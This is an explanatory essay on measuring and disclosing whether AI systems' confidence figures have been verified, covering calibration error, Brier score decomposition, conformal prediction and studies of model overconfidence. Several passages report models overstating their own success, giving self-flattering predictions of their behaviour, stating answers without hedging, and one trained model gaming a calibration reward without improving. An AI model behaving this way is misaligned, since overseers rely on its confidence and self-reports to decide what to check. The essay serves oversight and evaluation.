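# Disclosing whether an AI system's uncertainty estimates have been verified

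## What a confidence figure claims, and what it leaves unsaid

Many AI systems attach a confidence figure to what they produce. A diagnostic program may print "85%" beside a diagnosis, and a chatbot may answer a legal question and add that it is "fairly sure". The figure is an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. People who oversee these systems use it to decide which answers to accept and which to check. Some software automatically acts on answers above a threshold and sends the rest to a person.

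Suppose a program reads a scan and prints "malignant, 85%". "Malignant" is the answer, and 85% is the confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) treats the two as a pair of outputs that a network computes together for every input. Evidence that the confidence is reliable would show that when this program printed 85% on similar scans, about 85% of its answers were correct. To get that evidence, somebody must separately collect many answers, find out which were right, and compare the results with the stated confidence. The figure's verified status is whether anyone has done this and, if so, who did it, on what cases, when and with what result. The 85% on the screen looks the same whether it has been checked over years of cases or not at all.

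*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) checked one such set of figures. In August 2026 ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, with its estimated probability of resolving each, all at least 50%. The researchers then had the model attempt them, and dropped 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model's estimates for the remaining 87 averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine. Of the eight conjectures it had rated between 80% and 89%, it resolved three.

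The nine solutions are correct; the team had each one checked in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. But the confidence figures were bad, and a reader of the original list could not have known either fact. Accuracy and calibration can also differ in more ordinary settings. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 leading models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

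Underconfidence and overconfidence can both cause harm. In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) imagine a cancer-screening system that refers a case to a doctor whenever it estimates more than a 5% chance that it is wrong. An underconfident system would waste the doctor's time on cases it had right, while an overconfident one would lead to patients getting unnecessary treatment or missing treatment they need. They call calibration "a form of quality assurance for uncertainty estimates".

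### Calibration and the reliability diagram

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the example Guo and colleagues use, a system makes 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, and 80 of them should be correct. They define perfect calibration as

P(answer is right | stated confidence is p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a program that assigns each of 1,000 patients a 0.1 probability of cancer. If the program is calibrated, about 100 of them should have it. Calibration is therefore a property of a collection of answers. A single wrong answer given at 90% confidence doesn't show that the program is miscalibrated, since one in ten such answers should be wrong. An overseer who sees answers one at a time thus has little chance of noticing that the figures are off.

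Take a system that has answered 1,000 questions and used only three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Observed frequency | Stated minus observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 510 | 85% | 5 points |
| 70% | 300 | 180 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0 points |
| All answers | 1,000 | 740 | 74% | 6 points (mean confidence 80%) |

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability. Here it has three points, with observed frequencies of 0.85, 0.60 and 0.50 at stated probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal. The first two points lie below it, which indicates overconfidence, and the third lies on it. As Guo and colleagues note, the plain diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, so a reader could not tell that the 90% point represents six times as many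 answers as the 50% point.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. Write N for the total number of answers, nₖ for the number that received the stated probability pₖ, and fₖ for the fraction of those that were right. Then

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |fₖ − pₖ|

and for the example

ECE = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.06.

On average, weighted by use, the stated figure is six points away from the observed one.

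The difference between the system's mean confidence (0.80) and its accuracy (0.74) is also six points. It matches the ECE only because no group of answers was underconfident. If 240 of the 300 answers at 70% had been right instead of 180, accuracy would be 0.80, equal to mean confidence, and comparing the two averages would reveal no problem. The ECE would still be 0.06, because confidence would be five points too high in the 90% group and ten points too low in the 70% group. In the study of conjectures, the errors were all in the same direction, so the ECE of 0.513 is almost exactly the gap between the mean stated probability and the share of problems solved.

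Most systems state many different probabilities, so analysts group the answers into bands by stated probability before they compute an expected calibration error (ECE). Banding introduces its own errors because an overestimate and an underestimate in the same band can cancel out.

### The Brier score and its three parts

ECE compares groups. The Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasters, works answer by answer. With yᵢ equal to 1 if answer i was right and 0 if it was wrong, and pᵢ the confidence stated for it,

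Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A lower score is better. A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. Over the 1,000 answers the squares add up to 178, so the score is 0.178. A system that puts 50% on everything scores 0.25 regardless of which answers are right. The model in the conjecture study scored 0.351, so it would have done better by putting 50% on every problem.

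The score has a property that makes it hard to game. Suppose an answer has a true chance q of being right and the system states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The system's statement cannot change the last term. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so stating the true probability is always best. Statisticians call such a score a strictly proper scoring rule.

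A Brier score of 0.178 does not reveal whether the figures were badly calibrated or the questions were simply hard to call. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated these possibilities in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). With a for overall accuracy, and the other symbols as before, the split is

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

where

- reliability = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − pₖ)²
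- resolution = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − a)²
- uncertainty = a(1 − a)

The reliability term measures miscalibration, using squared differences where the ECE uses absolute ones, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how far accuracy within the differently rated groups differs from overall accuracy. Higher resolution is better, which is why the term is subtracted. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. In weather forecasting, the uncertainty term describes the weather and, as the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out, has nothing to do with how good the forecasts are. It still matters when someone compares Brier scores from two different tests. If a system gets 98% of an easy test right, uncertainty is only 0.0196, and even uninformative confidence figures will produce a score that looks excellent.

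For the 1,000 answers:

- reliability = 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.10² + 0.1 × 0² = 0.0045
- resolution = 0.6 × 0.11² + 0.3 × 0.14² + 0.1 × 0.24² = 0.0189
- uncertainty = 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924

and 0.0045 − 0.0189 + 0.1924 = 0.178, as before.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more intuitive way to reach the same numbers. It first replaces each stated figure with the frequency observed for it, so 90% becomes 85%, 70% becomes 60%, and 50% stays the same. The corrected figures score 0.1735. This improves on the original score by 0.0045, which is the reliability term, the part of the original score due to miscalibration. Replacing every figure with the overall accuracy, 74%, gives a score of 0.1924. The corrected figures improve on that by 0.0189, which is the resolution term, the amount the system gained by rating some answers higher than others.

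Relabelling 90% as 85% brings the reliability term to zero on these data. It does not change resolution, because the same 600 answers stay in the same group, with the same 90 errors among them. Zhu and Ebert conclude that, for weather forecasts in general, statistical adjustment can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution.

### Calibrated and useless

A second system that gave the same 1,000 answers with 74% confidence in each would be perfectly calibrated. Its reliability diagram would be a single point on the diagonal, and its ECE would be 0, compared with 0.06 for the original system. But its resolution would also be 0, and its Brier score of 0.1924 would be worse than the original's.

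Suppose an overseer has time to check 400 answers. With the original system, it makes sense to check everything rated 70% or 50%, and those 400 answers contain 170 of the 260 errors. The constant system gives every answer the same rating, so the overseer can only pick 400 at random, and these would contain about 104 errors. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a set of pictures, half of dogs and half of cats. A program that puts the probability of "dog" at 0.5 for every picture is calibrated, but its estimates don't help anyone tell which pictures show dogs.

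Some systems give nearly the same confidence figure for every answer, and expected calibration error (ECE) makes them look better than they are. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared several ways of scoring the answers of one small open language model, mostly on a reading-comprehension test. One method was their own classifier, which predicts correctness from the model's internal state. Four rows from their comparison illustrate the problem with ECE.

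| Source of the confidence score | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 |
| Average probability of the words in the answer | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.134 |
| Score the model states for itself | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 |
| Constant equal to overall accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

By ECE, the model's own stated score is three times better than the classifier's, but it is nearly useless for separating right answers from wrong ones. The model used only eight values over 10,705 answers, and a rule that accepted every answer scored above 0.5 let through almost all of them, including wrong ones. The same rule applied to the classifier's scores accepted 76% of the right answers, and 95% of the answers it accepted were right. The Brier scores don't show this difference either, since they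 are nearly equal at 0.15 and 0.16. Only splitting the Brier score into its components shows that the classifier's problem can be corrected. A perfect correction would remove the reliability term, which would lower the classifier's Brier score to about 0.09 but leave the stated score's at about 0.14.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found the same pattern in a different family of small models. It compared the confidence a model states in words with how often its answers agree when it is asked the same question ten times. On 842 questions, stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and the worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Its ECE was low because it stayed near the average. Both studies used models far smaller than the current leading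 ones, so the particular numbers may not carry over, but the arithmetic behind these scores does not depend on model size.

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward that penalised miscalibrated confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell during training, but it got no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It had mostly learned to shift its confidence among a few values it used often until its average confidence matched its accuracy.

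The model in the conjecture study is the opposite case, with terrible calibration but some resolution. Khaitan and colleagues computed the chance that a randomly chosen solved problem had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one. The result was 0.714, where guessing would give 0.5. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use the model's confidence figures to decide which conjectures to try first, but would be badly misled by reading any of them as a probability. The ranking result is much less certain than the finding of overconfidence, because there were only nine successes and several of them rested on related arguments.

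### Opposite errors in two subgroups

A system can have good calibration and good resolution overall and still be miscalibrated on particular topics. After the correction to the 1,000 answers, the largest group carries 85% confidence, and 510 of its 600 answers are right. Suppose 300 of these 600 answers concern drug doses, of which 285 (95%) are right, and 300 concern drug interactions, of which 225 (75%) are right. The stated confidence is then ten points too low for doses and ten points too high for interactions. These errors cancel, so the ECE over all 1,000 answers is 0 and the reliability diagram shows perfect calibration. But a pharmacist who asks only about interactions sees 85% confidence every time, and only 75% of those answers are right.

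The cancellation also depends on the mix of questions. If users start asking five questions about interactions for every one about doses, the share of answers given at 85% confidence that are correct drops to about 78%, even though the system has not changed. A verification result therefore holds only for a particular set of tasks, population, model version, settings and dates.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) treats the problem as one of fairness. It considers a lender that predicts who will repay a mortgage. In a community where few people can repay, the lender's algorithm might give everyone the community's average instead of distinguishing between applicants. That prediction is perfectly calibrated over the community, but it excludes every member who would have repaid. The paper proposes multicalibration, which requires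 calibration within each of a large collection of groups, which may overlap. For every group S in the collection and every stated value v, the members of S who receive v must have an average true probability within a small margin of v.

A predictor can't reasonably be expected to be calibrated for every possible group, because some groups can be identified only in hindsight. Once the outcomes are known, anyone can assemble a set of people who did better than predicted, some of whom were just lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a city with an 80% forecast of rain on each of ten days, where it rains on eight. The forecast looks much too high for the two dry days, but nobody could have picked those days out beforehand. The researchers therefore consider only groups that a reasonably simple computation can identify from the data available at the time, such as those defined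 by a combination of four attributes. They prove that multicalibration is achievable for such groups, and that adding it to an existing predictor need not reduce its accuracy.

*Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, advises pooling many cases to get trustworthy statistics, but warns that pooling can mask variations in performance when the cases are not alike. Splitting the cases by season or region reveals these differences, provided each subset has enough cases to support a conclusion. Anyone who checks an AI system's confidence faces the same tradeoff and has to decide which subgroups matter before looking at the results.

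### "Calibration" and "verification" in three fields

The methods for checking confidence figures come from several professions, which use the same words for different things.

| Field | "Calibration" | "Verification" |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Agreement of stated probabilities with observed frequencies; also the adjustment that produces it | Often, checking that an answer or a proof is correct |
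| Metrology (the science of measurement) | Comparing an instrument with a reference standard | Providing evidence that an item meets specified requirements |
| Meteorology | Often, statistical adjustment of forecasts; the agreement itself is "reliability" | Comparing forecasts with what happened |

The metrologist's meaning of "calibration" is the furthest from the others. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which maintains the international vocabulary of metrology, defines it as an operation that relates an instrument's readings to the values of measurement standards, including the uncertainties of both. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high can therefore have a valid calibration certificate, which will record the two-degree error. "Instrument calibration" is a safer name for this operation when AI systems are also under discussion. The vocabulary is being revised, and ISO/IEC's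 draft of the new edition, *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, has been in ballot since April 2026.

The word "reliability" can also mislead. In ordinary English, a reliable system is one that seldom fails, but in the meteorological sense a forecaster can be perfectly reliable while knowing only the long-run average. The Met Office, the British weather service, warns readers of its seasonal forecast page *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* that the word has a specialist definition there.

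Fields differ on whether "verification" means meeting a requirement. A meteorologist verifies a year of forecasts by comparing them with what happened, whatever the result. For a metrologist, the word implies that a requirement has been met, and JCGM's entry *verification* warns readers not to confuse it with calibration. Chemists follow the metrologists. IUPAC's *verification*, an entry in the terminology of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, gives the status "verified" to an item that has met its requirements. In machine learning, the term concerns the answer itself. The "verifier" in the training method that Wang and colleagues describe is a program that marks answers right or wrong, and it does not assess the confidence attached to them.

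A label reading "verified" beside an AI system's 85% could mean that somebody confirmed this particular answer, that somebody compared the system's past figures with outcomes, or that the figures met some standard. In the conjecture study, Lean confirmed the model's nine solutions, and Khaitan and colleagues compared its probabilities with the results. Somebody could call either check verification, even though the probabilities were too high by a factor of six.

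## Where AI confidence figures come from, and whether a model can vouch for its own

A confidence figure of 85% can come from several procedures, and the ways it can go wrong depend on which one produced it. Some procedures need only the model, while others also need answers that have already been graded.

### Ways to produce a confidence figure

The most direct source of a confidence figure is the network's own output. A program that sorts scans into a fixed list of diagnoses computes a probability for each one, and the largest serves as the confidence. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, so on a multiple-choice question the probability of the token "B" can serve as the confidence in answer B. Free text is harder because the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer. For example, "Paris"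 and "It's Paris" are equally right, but each takes probability from the other. Many users can't see these probabilities because, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the interfaces to models like GPT-4 and Claude do not expose them.

Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can also make token probabilities less reliable. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that the model's probabilities on a multiple-choice test were well calibrated before post-training and much less so afterward.

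Anyone can get a confidence figure from a model by asking for one. The model receives the question, sometimes with its own answer, and writes "85%" or "fairly sure" in its reply. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* that stated figures can still rank answers well. They gave 100 trivia questions to models from two families and computed AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has a higher figure than a random wrong one (guessing would give 0.5). The two models scored 0.956 and 0.937, but they made only nine and eight errors, so both scores are rough.

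The figures also depended on how the researchers asked. When they asked about the same answers again with equivalent prompts, the figures moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and those for 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Some stated figures carry no information. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a small agent with no training in self-prediction gave exactly 0.50 as its chance of success at the start of every task in a 64-task test. A model may also have good probabilities but not express them in its wording. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a model that is perfectly calibrated internally but states every answer without hedging, so users who trust it are wrong 30% of the time.

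A system can estimate confidence without asking the model for a number by putting the same question to it several times and using the share of answers that agree. The computation required rises in proportion to the number of runs, as Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024) note of repeated-run methods in *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI*. The method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. Meyer and colleagues used three extra runs per question, and all the runs supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Agreement reached an AUROC of only 0.765 and 0.790, well below that of the models' stated confidence. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg had found the opposite in small models, where agreement over ten runs had twice the resolution of stated confidence, so neither method is better in general.

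A separate trained predictor takes the question, and usually the model's answer, and outputs the probability that the answer is right. It needs graded answers to train on, and it may fail on questions unlike those. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained one on several models' past successes and failures. On a broad multiple-choice test, it predicted whether two other models' answers were correct with an expected calibration error (ECE) of at most 0.02. A much simpler use of graded answers is to correct the figures a model already produces. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended, divides the network's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. Analysts choose the number that best fits a set of graded answers. This changes how extreme the probabilities are but not which answer the model chooses.

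Conformal prediction produces a different kind of output. The system gives a set of answers, with a guarantee that the set contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. Canal, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment*, list two measures for judging such sets: how often they contain the truth, and how large they are. For a program that assigns probabilities to five diagnoses, the usual procedure is:

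1. Collect n past cases with known diagnoses that the program did not train on. Say n = 99.
2. Give each case a score s = 1 − (the probability the program assigned to the true diagnosis).
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the tolerated error rate. With α = 0.1, this is the 90th of the 99 scores. Call it t, and suppose it is 0.93.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − t, here 0.07.

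If the program assigns 0.62, 0.21, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.03, the set contains the first three diagnoses. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, that patient's score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% probability of landing in one of the first 90, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. This guarantee doesn't require the program's probabilities to be calibrated, but poor probabilities make the sets larger.

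The guarantee fails if the new patients differ from the old ones. It is also only an average over patients, so coverage could be 95% for common diseases and 60% for rare ones. And it's hard to apply to free text, which has no fixed list of candidate answers to include or leave out.

### How well calibrated current models and agents are

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very hard questions with short, checkable answers. Each model gives an answer and a confidence figure. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports accuracy and a root-mean-square calibration error. Like the ECE, this error measures the gaps between confidence and accuracy, but it squares them before averaging, so large gaps count for more. In December 2026 the most accurate model on the leaderboard got 54.8% right. In August 2025 the top score on an earlier copy of the leaderboard, Scale AI's *Humanity's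 Last Exam*, was 25.3%, which University of Sydney's *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* attributes to OpenAI's GPT-5.

A model that put 100% on every answer would have an error of about 100 minus its accuracy, which gives a useful comparison.

| Model on the leaderboard | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, top in August 2025 | 25.3 | 50 | 75 |
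| Most accurate, December 2026 | 54.8 | 39 | 45 |
| Second, December 2026 | 46.5 | 20 | 54 |
| Third, December 2026 | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |

The fall in the leader's error from 50 to 39 in sixteen months is weak evidence of progress, because accuracy more than doubled over that time and a more accurate model has less room to be overconfident. The December leader's error is not much lower than it would be if the model claimed certainty every time, and the third model's is barely lower. The second model has less than half the third's error at almost the same accuracy, so hard questions don't make high error unavoidable. Most of the less accurate models on the December list had errors above 45, including two that got 34.4% and 31.6% right and had errors of 46 and 49.

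The exam probably exaggerates overconfidence, at least for older models, because its makers kept only questions that several leading models of the time had failed. The makers didn't test the questions on newer models when selecting them, but newer models may share some of the older ones' mistakes.

Rabanser and colleagues studied agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks, many involving web research, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models, and the researchers suggest that post-training is getting better at reducing overconfidence. If so, post-training now improves calibration, whereas it worsened GPT-4's, though the GPT-4 result was based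 on token probabilities rather than stated confidence.

The improvement was uneven. On the customer-service tasks, all the agents were still severely overconfident, and for most of them, discarding low-confidence answers raised accuracy no more than discarding answers at random. On the general-assistant tasks, calibration was better, but the agents had not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse at it. Some apparent overconfidence comes from faulty tests. The researchers dropped 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because of errors such as wrong answer keys. Calibration looked worse with those tasks included, since an agent that solves a task but is marked wrong counts as overconfident.

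Programming agents show large gaps too. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Separate agents built on the same models then estimated the chance of success, either from the task and the existing code alone or after reading the proposed solution.

| Model | Measured success | Mean estimate after reading the solution | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after reading the solution |
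|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Reading the solution did not help the agents rank the tasks and may have made their rankings worse, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by nearly the same amount. Correcting GPT's original estimates with a curve fitted to the outcomes cut the ECE to 0.01, but left the ranking of solutions as weak as before.

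Smaller models seem to be worse at predicting their own success. In *Blind Spots* (2026), before starting tasks in a computer terminal, models estimated their chance of completing them. On the easier of two task sets, GLM-5.2, the best-calibrated model, overestimated by 13 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated by 38.

### When a model says it is well calibrated

Chatbots will usually answer when a user asks whether their confidence figures are well calibrated. But measuring calibration requires comparing many stated figures with outcomes, which a model does not do while writing its reply. An informed answer would have to draw on test results in the model's training text, general knowledge of how such models perform, or a record someone has given it.

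Training text gives a model a poor basis for vouching for its own confidence figures, because developers can test a model only once it exists. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the name of an AI system, a few public facts about it and some sample questions from a test, and asked what share of the test the system would get right. On seven tests older than the end of Claude's training data, the estimates explained 50% to 89% of the true differences between systems. On eight tests released afterwards, Claude was hardly better at ranking the systems than a rule that places newer ones higher. A model's knowledge of test results therefore ends at about the time its own results start to appear.

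Models' predictions of their own success also match measured results poorly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked each model to estimate its chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it, and separately had the model do the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most ranked the tasks better than chance.

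In a second experiment, each model considered nine paid jobs in a row, gaining a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them, and let it see its earlier attempts and their results. By the ninth job, every model's average predicted chance of success was still above 50%. Some models, including GPT-4.5 and the Claude Sonnet models, learned to turn down more jobs and made more money as a result.

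*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether a model's predictions about itself contain anything specific to that model. The researchers measured 12 models on nine evaluations, which covered accuracy and behaviours such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking policy. Each evaluation had many conditions, such as different school subjects. Each model predicted its own rate for every condition, and the researchers correlated these predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the patterns match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

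| Basis of the prediction | Average over evaluations | Accuracy evaluation only |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Model shown its own results on other conditions | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| A different model shown those same results | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Model asked about itself, shown the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Same, but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 | 0.40 |
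| Average measured rates of the other models | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The accuracy column is the most relevant to confidence. A model's account of where it does well was almost unrelated to where it did well, while the other models' measured results predicted this accurately. Part of the reason is that models do poorly on the same subjects, so there was little variation specific to each model to predict. Asking a model about itself did no better on behaviours where models differ more.

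Mentioning the model itself only made the answer more flattering. Models estimated lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they had only a description, and higher accuracy. The leading models were not detectably better than small ones at predicting their own behaviour, though the study could not rule out a small improvement.

Two other studies support this. *Generalized Correctness Models* had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B each predict whether its own and the other's answers to questions would be correct, without seeing those answers. If a model had private knowledge of its own abilities, it should have predicted its own results better than the other model did, but the researchers found little sign of this. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested 18 models on nine kinds of question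 about their own behaviour, including how likely they were to answer a given question correctly. They counted a model as skilled only if it beat a simple rule based on its measured record, such as always giving its true average. Current models showed limited skill by this standard. In one example, GPT-5.5 predicted that a misleading sentence would not change its answer to a simple arithmetic problem, but it then gave a different, wrong answer in nine out of ten trials. Training on such questions improved the predictions, but the improvements did not consistently indicate introspection.

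These results are compatible with the high AUROCs that Meyer and colleagues found. A model can use the wording of a question to judge its difficulty, and so rank its answers by likely correctness, without any information about how often its 85% confident answers have been right. None of these studies asked a model to report its own calibration error, so applying their results to a model's claim that it is well calibrated is an inference. But if models are this poor at predicting their own success rates, there is little reason to expect them to estimate the gap between those rates and their stated confidence accurately. Without a test record behind it, "my confidence is well calibrated" is just generated text, and it probably overstates the model's calibration.

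### Looking up the record instead

Blandfort and Pawar note that a system able to retrieve its own behavioural record could describe itself accurately without introspection. For confidence figures, the model would give an answer and a figure, such as 85%, and separate software would search stored test results for one that fits the case. If it found one, the overseer would see it beside the answer: "In a May 2026 test of this version on drug questions, 510 of 600 answers given at this confidence were right."

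The software should copy the record to the screen unchanged. If the model summarised it, the original problem would return, because the models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment stayed overconfident even when shown their own failures. The models in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment also used their own results less well than an outside model did.

Even a short record is better than a guess. Shan and colleagues estimate that Claude's opinion of a system is worth about four to eight graded answers from that system, and they combine the two with a simple formula. If m is the starting estimate and k of n graded answers were right, the new estimate is

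(k + 4m) / (n + 4).

An initial estimate of 0.8, weighted as four answers, drops to (8 + 3.2)/20 = 0.56 after a system gets 8 of 16 answers right. In the paper's simulations, the initial estimate made almost no difference after about seven answers. Checking calibration takes more data because it requires enough answers at each confidence level.

The record has to come from the same version of the model. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the training changed that behaviour, so the records partly described models that no longer existed. Settings matter too, since turning on reasoning changed how some models behaved. The wording of the request for confidence also matters, as the effect of asking for bugs shows. The records therefore need to identify the whole configuration that produced the figures, not just the product name.

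Matching the task is harder. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were noticeably better calibrated on general-assistant tasks than on customer service, so a record from one would mislead a user of the other. Even within a subject, a match can be too broad. The pharmacist in the earlier example would see the 85% result for all drug questions, when only 75% of the answers about interactions were right. Narrower categories avoid this but leave fewer cases in each. If a language model decides which category a question belongs to, its choice is generated text too and needs to be tested against questions that people have sorted. A fixed list of approved uses is cruder but much easier to check. Even a perfectly matched record is reliable only if the model behaves in use as it did under test.

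When nothing matches, the system should report that no test record covers this kind of question for this version. It should not substitute the nearest record or leave the model to supply the missing information. For a general-purpose chatbot this could be the usual result, because people ask about far more things than anyone has tested, and each new version starts with no record. The 85% may still be a good estimate, but the overseer has no evidence of whether it is.

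## How well calibration can be measured

An overseer wants to know how often the system will be right at a given confidence on further questions of the same kind. If 510 of 600 sampled answers at that confidence were right, the overseer can estimate this only to within a few percentage points.

### Margins of error for the 1,000 answers

When a fraction f of n answers were right, the usual 95% interval for the underlying frequency is

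f ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n).

The table applies this formula to the earlier system with three confidence levels, and then to a sample a tenth the size with the same observed frequencies.

| Stated confidence | Observed frequency | Interval from 1,000 answers | Interval from 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 82.1% to 87.9% (± 2.9 points, 600 answers) | 76% to 94% (± 9 points, 60 answers) |
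| 70% | 60% | 54.5% to 65.5% (± 5.5 points, 300 answers) | 42% to 78% (± 18 points, 30 answers) |
| 50% | 50% | 40.2% to 59.8% (± 9.8 points, 100 answers) | 19% to 81% (± 31 points, 10 answers) |

With 1,000 answers, the stated confidence levels of 90% and 70% both lie outside their intervals, so a verifier can report overconfidence at both levels. With 100 answers, they lie inside, and the same gaps of 5 and 10 points could be due to chance. At the 50% level, the observed frequency matches the stated one in both samples, but a match in a small sample is weak evidence of calibration, and even the larger sample is compatible with a true frequency of 41% or 59%.

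The margins shrink only with the square root of the sample size, so estimating a frequency near 85% to within one point takes about 4,900 answers at that confidence level alone. The formula holds only if the answers are independent. If the 600 answers came from asking 60 questions ten times each, and the system gave the same answer each time, they would provide only as much information as 60 answers, with a margin of 9 points.

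### Two opposite biases in ECE

Chance makes the estimated expected calibration error (ECE) too high. Even if the system's three confidence levels were perfectly calibrated, the observed frequencies in a sample of 1,000 answers would differ slightly from 90%, 70% and 50%, and a difference in either direction adds to the ECE. The estimate would average about 0.016, although the true value would be 0. With 100 answers it would average about 0.05, close to the 0.06 measured for the miscalibrated system. More confidence levels increase the bias because each level has fewer answers. If a calibrated system spread 1,000 answers evenly over 100 confidence levels around 80%, its estimated ECE would be about 0.1.

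Kumar and colleagues analysed a correction that meteorologists had devised for the squared version of the error, which is the reliability term of the Brier score. It subtracts from each group's squared gap the amount that chance contributes on average:

Σₖ (nₖ/N) · [(fₖ − pₖ)² − fₖ(1 − fₖ)/(nₖ − 1)].

The correction lowers the reliability term for the 1,000 answers from 0.0045 to 0.0039. For 100 answers with the same frequencies, it subtracts 0.0066, more than the whole term, so the estimate becomes slightly negative. This means that the gaps are no larger than chance would produce.

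The correction also reduces the number of answers a verifier needs. Without it, getting within 50% of the true squared error takes a sample roughly proportional to the number of different figures the system can state. With it, the sample is roughly proportional to the square root of that number. Going from 4 figures to 100 multiplies the sample needed by about 25 without the correction and by about 5 with it. In both cases, a calibration error half as large takes four times the sample to measure. These results assume that every figure comes up reasonably often.

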